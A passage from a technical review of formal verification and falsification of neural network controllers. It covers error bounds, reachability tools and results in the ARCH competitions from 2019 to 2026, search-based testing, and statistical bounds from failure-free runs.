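| 1 s | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| 2 s | 1.3 | 0.025 |
| 5 s | about 550 | 0.025 |

At one second, the general bound is usable. If the model's angles all lie between 0.16 and 0.84 at that moment, the physical pendulum's angle lies between 0 and 1. A counterexample found in the model also applies to the physical pendulum if the violation is larger than the bound. At five seconds the bound is useless, because no requirement for a pendulum has a margin of 550 radians.

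The general bound is often far too pessimistic because it allows for the worst case, in which any gap between two runs makes the gap grow faster. In a *contracting* loop, any two runs of the model move closer together at some rate c. The inequality becomes e′ ≤ d − c e, and the gap never exceeds d/c. The last column shows this bound for c = 2. The system x′ = −2x has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and also contracts at rate 2, so both columns apply to it. The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, but not whether that dependence makes the gap shrink or grow.

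Feedback can therefore make the general bound worse while making the system less sensitive. Take the two-constant rule from the previous section, T = −0.75θ − 0.5θ′, and let it update continuously. The pendulum's equation becomes

θ″ = 2 sin θ − 6θ − 4θ′

For angles between 0 and 1.2, L rises from 2 to about 6.65, and the general bound at one second rises from 0.16 to about 5.8 radians, almost a full turn. But this loop contracts. If we measure the distance between two runs by combining the difference in θ with the difference in θ′ + 2θ, that distance shrinks at a rate of at least 1.5. The error in the angle therefore stays below 0.05/1.5, or about 0.033 radians, however long the run lasts. To use this argument for a neural network, someone would have to show that the network's own loop contracts.

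Both bounds depend on d, which has to come from measurements because it can't be derived from a proof about the model. It must hold in every state that the physical system visits, including states nobody measured. If the plant has a flexible rod or a slow motor, the model may lack some of the state variables, and then a single number d may not describe the mismatch. For a pendulum in Earth's gravity, the benchmark's acceleration is wrong by up to 16 rad/s² at the edge of the initial set, which is too much for either bound to be useful.

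A probability of model error can replace the fixed limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on proving AI systems safe, gives a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its requirement in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the pendulum's 20 steps and ε = 1%, that is about 82%. Over a full day of such steps, even a one-in-a-million chance of error per step lowers the guarantee to about 18%. The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε whatever happened at earlier steps. Without that assumption, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is 80% for the pendulum and gives no guarantee for the full day.

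Even if the model is perfect, the requirement may be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether 36 of the drone networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found genuine counterexamples for 35 of them, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexamples therefore showed that the requirement was poor, not that the networks were dangerous.

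### From one controller to learned controllers in general

The airplane's network is a learned controller that violates its requirement, so the claim that all learned controllers are safe is false. People are more likely to draw a looser conclusion, such as that most are safe or that tools can usually verify them.

Success rates on benchmarks can't show how often a tool would succeed on a wider population of cases. In 2026, CORA verified 14 of 23 instances and falsified 7. Estimating rates for a wider population would require defining that population and drawing cases from it at random, but the competition's organisers chose the cases by consensus. Adding more benchmarks chosen in the same way wouldn't help. The rates also depend on how the organisers divide benchmarks into instances. Collision avoidance supplies 8 of the 23 because they split it by climb rate and pilot behaviour. Without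 it, the verified share rises from 61% to 73% and the falsified share drops from 30% to 13%.

A better argument for extrapolating is that small and large ReLU networks consist of the same parts, so the same algorithm applies to both and one soundness theorem covers them. The networks being verified have also grown. Katz and colleagues report that earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while their own method verified properties of networks with 300 neurons. The competition now includes closed loops with networks of several hundred neurons.

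This trend is hard to extend, however. Sasaki and colleagues call the competition's networks fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. Neuron count may also be the wrong measure to extrapolate from. CROWN-Reach verified the unicycle, whose network has 500 hidden neurons, in about 11 seconds, but needed almost an hour for the quadrotor, whose network has 192. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and the unicycle four, and CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces.

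Failures can be more informative than successes if someone can explain them. Most tools do poorly on the cart-pole, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cause is its frequent control updates, since the computed bounds can loosen at each one. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. If this explanation is right, other controllers with many updates should cause similar trouble, whatever they control. Researchers can test this by changing the update rate and keeping everything else fixed.

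The navigation result also suggests a general mechanism by which training on sets of states makes a network easier to verify. But it comes from comparing only two networks on one task, and another pair might differ less. The mechanism gives researchers a reason to look for the same effect in other networks and tasks, and a general claim needs evidence from those trials.

Dalrymple and colleagues use control examples to support a much wider programme. They want AI systems to come with a mathematical model of their surroundings, a safety specification and a proof that connects the two. They cite work on controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as evidence that engineers can sometimes build such a model by hand, and they call writing specifications "routine" in automated controller design. These examples support the approach for settings that are known or controllable, and Dalrymple and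 colleagues present them that way. They accept that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with people or the world economy, and they propose machine-generated models for those cases. The control examples are not evidence that machine-generated models would be good enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

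## Formal proofs on small controllers

All four tools in the 2026 ARCH competition use *reachability analysis*, which computes a set containing every state the closed loop can enter. The main difficulty is keeping this set tight enough for a proof.

### One control period at a time

The calculation repeats the same steps at every control update, which for the single pendulum means twenty times in one second.

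The tool begins by enclosing the network's output. It takes a set of possible states, such as all angles from 1.0 to 1.175 with velocities from 0 to 0.2, and works through the network layer by layer. A ReLU neuron that is on for every state in the set, or off for every state, causes no trouble because it acts as a straight line. The errors come from neurons that are on for some of the states and off for others. Suppose a neuron's input sum z can be anything from −1 to 1. Its output, max(0, z), has a kink at zero, so the tool encloses it between two parallel lines:

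0.5z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5

The band between the lines is 0.5 high, and that uncertainty passes to the next layer. The band would be 0.05 high if z ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1, and there would be no error if z ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, because the neuron would always be on.

Next, the tool advances the plant to the following update while the torque stays constant. The pendulum's equation has no simple exact solution, so CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with a guaranteed bound on the error. From angle θ and velocity θ′, with torque T, the angle after a time t is

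θ(t) = θ + θ′t + ½(2 sin θ + 8T)t² + error

As long as the pendulum turns more slowly than 1 rad/s, the error is at most 2t³/6, or about 0.00004 radians over 0.05 seconds. A higher-order polynomial has a smaller error but takes longer to compute, and JuliaReach's developers choose the order separately for each problem. Since the pendulum's requirement applies at every moment in its time window, the tool must also enclose the motion between updates.

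The region at the end of the period becomes the set of possible states for the next period, and the tool repeats the process, starting with the network.

If the final region is too loose, the tool can split the initial set. In a smaller piece, fewer neurons switch between on and off, and the bands around the remaining ones are narrower. The number of pieces needed depends heavily on how tight the tool's enclosures are before splitting. In the 2025 competition, NNV split the pendulum's initial set into 35 × 40 = 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds on the same computer (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

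### Why errors grow in a loop

A plant with a single state variable x is enough to show the problem. Let the plant follow the rule

x(next) = x + u

and let the controller be u = −0.5x. Together they give x(next) = 0.5x, so any range of states halves in width at every step.

Suppose a tool bounds the controller and the plant separately. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then u lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The tool adds the two ranges and gets a next state between −0.15 and 0.15. This bound is correct, but it allows for combinations that can't occur, such as x = 0.1 with u = 0.05, because the controller always outputs −0.05 when x is 0.1. Since the tool ignores the link between x and u, the range it computes grows by half at this step, while the true range shrinks by half.

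| Steps | True width | Computed width without the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 0.0000002 | 665 |

After ten steps, the controller has brought the state almost exactly to zero, but the tool's bounds look like those of an unstable system.

Splitting the initial set helps, but each piece still grows by half at every step, so the number of pieces required rises quickly with the number of steps. To prove that the state is between −0.1 and 0.1 after ten steps, the tool needs 58 pieces, and for twenty steps it needs about 3,300. If a plant had four state variables and each needed 58 pieces, the total would be over 11 million.

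A better remedy is to preserve the link by writing the state as x = 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The command is then u = −0.05e, and their sum is 0.05e, which has the correct width. JuliaReach analyses the network using *zonotopes*, which are sets described by several such shared unknowns. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the unknowns and can therefore represent curved sets. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with the Taylor models of the plant.

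With a neural network, the link is only approximate because of the bands around the neurons. Suppose the tool can establish that u = −0.5x + r, where r is an error between −0.01 and 0.01. The computed width then follows

width(next) = 0.5 × width + 0.02

The width of the computed set shrinks from 0.2 towards 0.04. At that width the set is still much wider than the true one, but it is stable and often good enough for a proof. The errors stay bounded because the loop contracts. In a loop that neither contracts nor expands, the width would grow by 0.02 at every step.

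The shape of the enclosure also affects how tight the bounds are. In TORA, a cart on a spring oscillates without friction. If we ignore the arm's small influence, the cart's position and velocity trace a circle, and a square of starting states rotates without changing size. If a tool draws a new upright box around the rotated square once a second, the sides of the box grow by about 38% each time. A box 0.1 wide becomes 2.5 wide after ten seconds and then extends past the benchmark's limit of ±2, even though the true set hasn't grown. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*.

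GoTube, a tool in the 2024 competition, avoids the wrapping effect by not passing errors from one time step to the next. It solves a series of optimisation problems to build a tube around all the runs (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). The tube is guaranteed only up to a confidence level that the user chooses, so a "verified" result from GoTube is statistical and is weaker evidence than the other tools' proofs.

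### The results of 2026

Sasaki and colleagues ran the four tools on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory, but the networks are small. Even the airplane controller, which has the most inputs and outputs, has only 12 inputs and 6 outputs.

The table gives the most informative results, with times in seconds. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues report no result. Immrax's column is separate because the tool analyses a loop whose commands change continuously.

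| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 | Verified, 0.6 | Verified, 4.1 | Falsified, 0.03 |
| Cruise control | Verified, 3.2 | Verified, 2.9 | Verified, 0.5 | Verified, 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU network | Verified, 9.0 | Verified, 2.9 | Verified, 66 | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Unknown | Verified, 67 | Verified, 825 | – |
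| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Falsified, 5.6 | Falsified, 1.2 | Falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 | Falsified, 6.1 | Falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | Verified, 5.2 | Verified, 3.2 | Verified, 7.2 | Contradictory, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 | Verified, 3,466 | Unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training | Verified, 412 | Verified, 135 | Not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust training | Verified, 2.3 | Verified, 22 | Verified, 7.6 | Verified, 33 |
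| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | Verified on a smaller initial set, 227 | Unknown | – | – |

For every problem except docking and the cart-pole, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample for the full initial set. No tool was best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it returned "unknown" for the less robust double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. It is therefore worth trying several tools on a new controller, because an "unknown" may only reflect one tool's weaknesses.

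A proof that uses fewer pieces can take longer. For the less robust double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took almost 14 minutes. CROWN-Reach can work on many pieces in parallel, which probably explains some of the difference. For the TORA network in the table, JuliaReach analysed 240 pieces one after another, though its developers note that they could have run these in parallel.

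CORA verified the cart-pole controller for only a small part of the original initial set. Its developers cut the set's radius to 40% along each of the four dimensions, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. The proof covers a pole that starts within 0.04 radians (a little over two degrees) of upright. CROWN-Reach's entry in the table is for an instance that Sasaki and colleagues call "Balancing", which is presumably the same problem.

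The reason docking remains unsolved is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and both speed and distance involve square roots of sums of squares. However, CORA's developers report that their computed region grows uncontrollably over time, which would prevent a proof even if the speed limit were simple.

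The tight starting conditions probably contribute. JuliaReach verified the docking controller after its developers halved the range of initial velocities. In the corner nearest the target, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, this lowers the highest starting speed from 0.396 to 0.198 m/s. With the full range, overestimating the speed by less than 0.01 m/s is enough to make the proof fail. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the curved limit with a constant one and running the tools again. If the tools still fail, the curved shape of the limit is not the main cause.

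### When holding the command decides the result

Immrax's counterexample for the single pendulum doesn't conflict with the other tools' proofs, because continuous feedback and held commands produce different closed-loop systems. The failing run starts at the upper corner of the initial set, with an angle of 1.175 and a velocity of 0.2, and the pendulum is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

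The controller does worse when it can react immediately, and the two-constant rule from earlier, T = −0.75θ − 0.5θ′, suggests why. Under this rule, the torque decreases as the pendulum speeds up towards upright. If the motor holds each command for 0.05 seconds, each reduction arrives slightly late, so the motor pushes harder for longer. From the same corner, the pendulum gets back to 1 radian after about 0.34 seconds with held commands and about 0.36 seconds with continuous ones.

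This difference is harmless for the two-constant rule because the deadline is half a second. The benchmark's network has much less time to spare, and it misses the deadline even with held commands if the pendulum starts at 1.2 radians instead of 1.175. A delay of a few hundredths of a second could therefore explain the two results, although Sasaki and colleagues don't analyse the cause.

The more often a controller updates its command, the more closely the loop resembles the continuous one. If an engineer shortened this pendulum's update interval far enough, the network would break a requirement that it now provably meets. A proof about a sampled controller therefore applies to a specific network and update interval, and changing either requires a new proof.

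It also limits what we can conclude from immrax's other results. The tool verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds, faster than any other, but its proof assumes the car's controller responds continuously. The benchmark's controller updates every 0.1 seconds, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Training a network so that a proof is easier

The navigation problem, which has two networks of the same size, shows how much the training method can matter. The standard network learned from individual states, while the robust one learned from its response to whole sets of states at once.

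CORA could verify the standard network only with repeated splitting, which took 412 seconds, against 2.3 for the robust one. Other tools also verified the robust network more easily. CROWN-Reach used 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust network, against 640 pieces and 135 seconds for the standard one. JuliaReach and, in 2025, NNV could verify only the robust network. Since these tools enclose sets in different ways, the advantage is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm. Its size depends on the tool, though, as the robust network was about 180 times faster to verify with CORA but only six times faster with CROWN-Reach.

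The one-variable example suggests how such training could help. If the controller is u = −kx, a tool that discards the link between x and u computes a width that grows by a factor of 1 + k at each step. After ten steps, the width is 11.5 with k = 0.5 and 0.52 with k = 0.1. A network that responds less sharply to changes in the state is easier to enclose, and training on sets should favour such networks.

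Training for easy verification could produce a worse controller. In the same example, with k = 0.1, the true width after ten steps is 0.07 instead of 0.0002, so the gentler controller is much slower to bring the state to zero. Both navigation networks meet the benchmark's requirement, but Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how directly the robot reaches its goal or how much effort it uses. Engineers would need that comparison before deciding whether to train for an easier proof.

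If the effect holds up on other tasks, an engineer whose proof fails could retrain the network instead of waiting for a better tool. This option doesn't exist when someone else has supplied a finished controller, as in most of the competition's problems.

### Verdicts that are easy to misread

The verdicts on the double pendulum's "more robust" and "less robust" controllers can't be compared, because the two must meet different requirements. All four state variables can start as high as 1.3, which is 0.2 below the more robust controller's upper limit and 0.7 below the less robust one's. The controllers also update at different intervals, 0.02 and 0.05 seconds. Researchers would have to test both against the same requirement to find out which is more robust, and Sasaki and colleagues report no such test.

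The airplane's failure is also weaker evidence about its network than it seems. Each of the three attitude angles can start at exactly 1, which is also the limit, so a controller may have no margin. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) write in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* that when JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable, one of the angles broke its limit immediately. JuliaReach's developers disregarded that violation to get a less trivial result and found that the airplane drifted too far sideways within four control periods. The organisers have since doubled the permitted sideways distance, but the limits and starting ranges for the angles are the same in 2026.

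It is hard to tell whether immrax falsified or verified attitude control, because the table lists it as falsified and the text as verified. Sasaki and colleagues' discussion lists attitude control among the problems where continuous feedback most visibly changes the outcome, which fits the table. The 2025 report has the same contradiction, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues add there that immrax found counterexamples for both the pendulum and attitude control. Both reports identify a failing starting state for the pendulum but give none for attitude control, so a reader can't settle the question by simulating a single run.

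The wording of the problem adds to the confusion. Sasaki and colleagues require that the system never reach an unsafe region, but then say they want to show that this specification "does not hold", which literally means proving that the system is unsafe. The CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach teams all took the goal to be avoiding the region and reported that they had verified it. An error or a misunderstanding about the meaning of "falsified" seems more likely than a real disagreement between the tools, but the reports don't contain enough information to decide.

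### What has improved since 2019

The competition has grown since its first edition, mostly before 2025.

| Year | Tools | Problems | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | First edition |
| 2022 | 4 | 10 | Success rate of 75%, up from 60% in 2021 |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | Shared hardware; two of the three tools verify more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 5 | 12 | Two new problems and three changed requirements; some proofs up to ten times faster |
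| 2025 | 5 | 12 | One more instance solved, by CORA |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | Verdicts essentially unchanged; several faster proofs by JuliaReach |

The quadrotor shows the clearest gain in speed. In 2022, CORA took 3,942 seconds to verify it and another tool, POLAR, took 647. In 2026, CORA took 33 seconds for the same initial set and requirement. The 2022 CORA run used a developer's own computer and the 2026 run used the shared server, so the comparison isn't exact, but different hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of about 120. One possible reason is a new feature in CORA, described by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, that automatically tightens the bounds around individual neurons.

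NNV made similar progress on one of the TORA networks. It took an hour and 17 minutes in 2022 and about a minute in 2025, with 768 pieces both times.

For the TORA network with ReLU neurons, JuliaReach's time fell from 34 minutes in 2022 to 232 seconds in 2025 and 66 seconds in 2026, with 240 pieces each time. Between 2022 and 2025, the developers lowered the order of the polynomials in time from 8 to 3 and relaxed the error tolerance from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03. Part of the first speedup therefore came from using a much cruder calculation that was still good enough. The settings and hardware didn't change between 2025 and 2026, so the second speedup came from the software. Sasaki and colleagues credit a major rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries. After the rewrite, however, JuliaReach's time for the robust navigation network rose from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds.

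Some progress doesn't appear in the verdicts. JuliaReach has returned "unknown" for docking since the problem was introduced in 2022. That year, it could prove the requirement only for starting positions in a square 2 metres wide and velocities within ±0.01 m/s. By 2025, it could prove the requirement for the full 36-metre range of positions and velocities within ±0.14 m/s. That set has more than 60,000 times the volume of the earlier one and makes up a quarter of the benchmark's full initial set. A competition would show such gains if it recorded the largest set each tool could verify.

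The standard of evidence for counterexamples has also risen. In 2022 CORA reported a violation as soon as an ordinary simulation broke the requirement. Since 2023 it has confirmed each violating run with guaranteed bounds.

### Changes in the problems that look like progress

Some verdicts changed because the organisers changed the benchmark. In 2022 all four tools falsified the single pendulum, and in 2026 every tool that modelled held commands verified it. The 2022 verdicts were correct, because the initial set then included angles up to 1.2 radians, from which the pendulum misses its deadline. The set now stops at 1.175 radians.

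The limits for the less robust double pendulum changed in the same way. In 2022 its state variables had to stay between −1.0 and 1.7, and all four tools found violations. The limits are now −1.7 and 2, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach can prove that the variables stay within them.

Anyone who compared the number of "verified" results in 2022 and 2026 would wrongly attribute both of these changes to the tools. Such a count should leave out the three problems whose requirements changed (the two pendulums and the airplane) or treat their old and new versions as separate problems.

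There is still good reason to alter a benchmark like this, because an instance that is easy to falsify hardly tests a tool's ability to construct proofs. A single bad run is enough to falsify the requirement, and finding one from the corner of the initial set takes a fraction of a second. The organisers shrank the pendulum's initial set slightly, and the requirement now holds, but by a narrow margin that makes it hard to prove. They don't explain the change, so this may not have been their reason.

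### What has not improved

The size of the networks has barely changed. Sasaki and colleagues give the same limits that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave in 2022, a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Both groups note that tools can analyse larger networks when no plant is involved. At least within this competition, better algorithms have so far shortened the proofs for small controllers more than they have extended proofs to large ones.

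As in 2022, JuliaReach can verify the quadrotor only for starting states within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4.

The proofs also cover only a fixed length of time. In 2022 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues pointed out that none of the tools tried to prove safety for an unlimited time, and called such proofs a promising direction. One way to construct one is to check whether the computed region ever falls inside an earlier one. In the one-variable example, the range from −0.1 to 0.1 shrinks after one step to a range from −0.05 to 0.05. The new range lies inside the old one, so the state can never leave the old range, and a single step proves safety for all time. If the method discards the link between x and u, the computed range grows and the check fails, so tight enclosures help with unlimited-time proofs as well as fixed-time ones.

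Such a check may not succeed, even for a safe controller. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that reachability for nonlinear plants is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer every such question correctly in finite time. The pendulum avoids this difficulty because its requirement covers only one second, but a balancing robot has to stay upright for as long as it is switched on.

They also planned to add plants that switch between equations of motion, as a walking robot does when its foot touches the ground. The two problems added since, navigation and the cart-pole, each have a single set of equations.

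### What the organisers want next

Sasaki and colleagues ask for harder benchmarks, with larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more demanding requirements. The verdicts have not changed since 2025, and harder benchmarks would address that.

The organisers also want a standard file format that states the initial set, the requirement, the update interval and how the controller connects to the plant. Competitors now write their own version of each problem from a plain text description. In 2022 the organisers planned to adopt a format from the competition for isolated networks, but four years later a common format is still only a proposal.

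A shared format would help with several of the difficulties described above, which come from ambiguity about the question being asked. With a precise file for attitude control, "falsified" could have only one meaning. If the file also specified the update interval, anyone using a tool that assumes continuous feedback would have to state that they were solving a different problem. And when the organisers changed an initial set, the new file would make it obvious that earlier and later results are not comparable.

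## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

When a proof tool returns "unknown", or a system is too large for proof, researchers can still try falsification, which means searching for a run in which the system fails. A successful search produces a run that anyone can replay, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Neither result shows how often the system would fail in use.

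### From a requirement to a score

In the cruise control system that Song and colleagues tested, the gap to the car in front must never fall below a safe distance during a 50-second run. The search can vary only the front car's acceleration. The robustness of a run is the smallest value of

gap − safe distance

at any time during the run. As with the pendulum, a negative score means a violation, and the search tries to make the score as low as possible.

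Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres apart, and the safe distance at that speed is 38 metres. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the run last three seconds and let the controller hold its speed whatever happens. If the front car brakes at a constant rate of a m/s², the gap shrinks by 4.5a metres and the robustness is

12 − 4.5a

Braking at 1 m/s² gives a score of 7.5, and braking at 2 m/s² gives a score of 3. Braking at 3 m/s² gives a score of −1.5, so that run is a counterexample. If each run were only marked pass or fail, the first two would look the same. The scores show that harder braking brings the cars closer to a violation, so the algorithm should try that next.

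The input is usually a signal that changes over time, and researchers make the search manageable by dividing the signal into segments. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes two such problems with neural network controllers, from the ARCH competition's category for falsification tools. One controller positions a levitating magnet. In the restricted version of this problem, the target position takes three successive values in 40 seconds, so the search chooses three numbers. The other controller must keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run, and the search chooses 20 successive steam flows between 3.99 and 4.01.

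Robustness can mislead a search when a requirement combines different quantities. In an example from Khandait and colleagues, a car with an automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. A counterexample must keep the engine below 3,000 for the full 30 seconds while the car reaches 35 in the first four. The standard robustness is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed. If the engine peaks at 3,200 and the car at 30, the two numbers are 200 and 5, so the score is 200. Raising the car's peak speed to 34 brings it closer to the limit but leaves the score at 200. Corso and colleagues note that rescaling the variables can help, but engineers may not know their ranges in advance.

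### Conventional and learned controllers under the same searches

Song and colleagues ran one of the main early comparisons of falsification on conventional and learned controllers. They searched for failures in 9 conventional controllers and 23 learned through reinforcement learning, for 9 Simulink systems that they chose partly for industrial realism.

Each of the nine systems was first simulated with 100 random inputs. On the main safety requirement, the conventional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones in seven systems. In the other two, the steam condenser and the water tank, the conventional controllers briefly exceeded the permitted error. The learned controllers were worse at parking a car and running a wind turbine.

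Song and colleagues used four search algorithms from two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo. Nelder–Mead moves a small group of test inputs towards lower scores. CMA-ES samples new inputs around promising ones and adjusts how widely it samples. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck at a local minimum. SOAR fits a statistical model to the scores and restarts the search in new places. They ran 30 trials of each algorithm on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial.

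The table shows, for some of the controllers, how many of the 30 trials found a violation. TD3, PPO and DDPG are reinforcement learning methods.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
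| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor, each of three learned controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, each of two learned controllers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The learned parking controllers failed at the first simulation in every trial, so their results don't measure how well the algorithms search. It is also unclear why these controllers were included. Song and colleagues say they searched only systems that had passed all the random runs, but a controller that always fails immediately is unlikely to have done so. They may have meant systems with at least one controller that passed, which was true of all nine.

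### What an unsuccessful search means

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. Some of their searches did miss failures. For the TD3 cruise controller, simulated annealing and SOAR found no violations in 60 trials, while Nelder–Mead found violations in 25 of its 30. The reverse happened with the conventional fuel controller, where only simulated annealing and SOAR found violations. So an algorithm can miss real failures in both learned and conventional controllers.

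A fairer test is to compare success rates on controllers that are known to fail. Across cruise control, the reactor, fuel control, the condenser, lane keeping and parking, five of the six conventional controllers and 10 of the 18 learned ones were falsified by at least one algorithm. On these controllers, the algorithms succeeded in 65% of trials for the conventional group and 60% for the learned group. Without the controllers that failed at the first simulation, the rates are 56% and 50%. These differences are small for so few controllers. The comparison leaves out any failures that all four algorithms missed, and learned controllers may have more of these.

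No algorithm found a violation for the other eight learned controllers in these six systems. The controllers may be safe, or the searches may have been too weak, and the success counts alone are not enough to tell which. If the controllers are safe, finding nothing is the correct result and doesn't count against falsification.

For the reactor, other evidence suggests that the neural network controllers are safer than the conventional one. The same algorithms falsified the conventional controller in 118 of 120 trials, so they can find violations in this plant. In the random runs, the TD3 controller also had smaller maximum errors than the conventional one over the five seconds that the safety requirement covers.

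Song and colleagues also combined the conventional and TD3 reactor controllers. The searches found violations in 90 of 120 trials when the system chose between the controllers at random once a second, but only one when it averaged their commands. The searches can therefore find failures even when a learned controller is part of the loop, although the abrupt switching may have caused many of these failures. A proof, or simulation on a fine grid of inputs, would show more directly whether the learned reactor controllers are safe.

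### Does a guided search beat random testing?

A new search method may look good because its competitors are weak or because the comparison contains mistakes. An example is MDPFuzz, which Pang and others introduced in 2022. It is a fuzzer, a program that keeps a pool of test inputs and makes small random changes to them. MDPFuzz adds a changed input to the pool if the controller earned less reward or if the run passed through unfamiliar states. The second rule, called coverage guidance, was its main new feature. Pang and others reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than a simpler fuzzer without coverage guidance.

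In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In a cooperative navigation task, the pool stored the live simulation state instead of a copy, so its entries changed into end states and later tests could begin with a task that the controller had already failed or completed. After Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed this and two other bugs, the simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four original tasks.

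They also rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and added a random testing baseline, which the original study lacked. They gave each method 5,000 tests on seven tasks, including the cart-pole and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 175% more in collision avoidance and 33% more in a driving simulator. MDPFuzz was also slower, because in six of the tasks it spent more time calculating coverage than testing the controller. None of the 20 combinations of settings they tried justified the extra computation.

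The replication therefore undermines the claim that coverage guidance helps, but it supports guided search more generally. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. They did no better than random testing in the seventh, landing a simulated spacecraft, where only the initial push on the craft varied. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced pushes and found that about 0.5% led to failure. These failures were denser in some regions than in others, which should have helped the fuzzers.

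In the driving and cooperative navigation tasks, the fuzzers found more failures than random testing did, but most fell into a few groups. The failures from random testing were more varied, so an engineer looking for different defects to repair might learn more from them.

In the 2026 ARCH falsification category, the teams behind the eight participating tools had to submit the inputs that caused each reported violation, and an organiser checked whether those inputs really broke the requirement. There is no equivalent check when a tool finds no violation. The 2025 edition alone added five new models to the suite of problems, according to Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*.

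Comparing the tools is still difficult because they use different amounts of simulation and prior knowledge. ATheNA was allowed up to 1,500 simulations per search, while CRLFal, which trains a second learned agent to choose harmful inputs, was allowed 100. ATheNA also combines robustness with a score that its developers wrote by hand after studying each model. For the steam condenser, this score favours large swings in steam flow around the time of the check. Engineers can reasonably use such knowledge of their own system, but ATheNA's results then depend partly on its developers' insight. A user with a new system would need to study it before writing a similar score.

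### What failure-free random runs can establish

Random testing is often a poor way to find failures, but if a set of random runs produces none, researchers can state precisely how common failures could be.

Suppose that a run fails with unknown probability p when its inputs follow a stated distribution. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long series of successes is unlikely. At 95% confidence, we can reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is

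p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure-free runs | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

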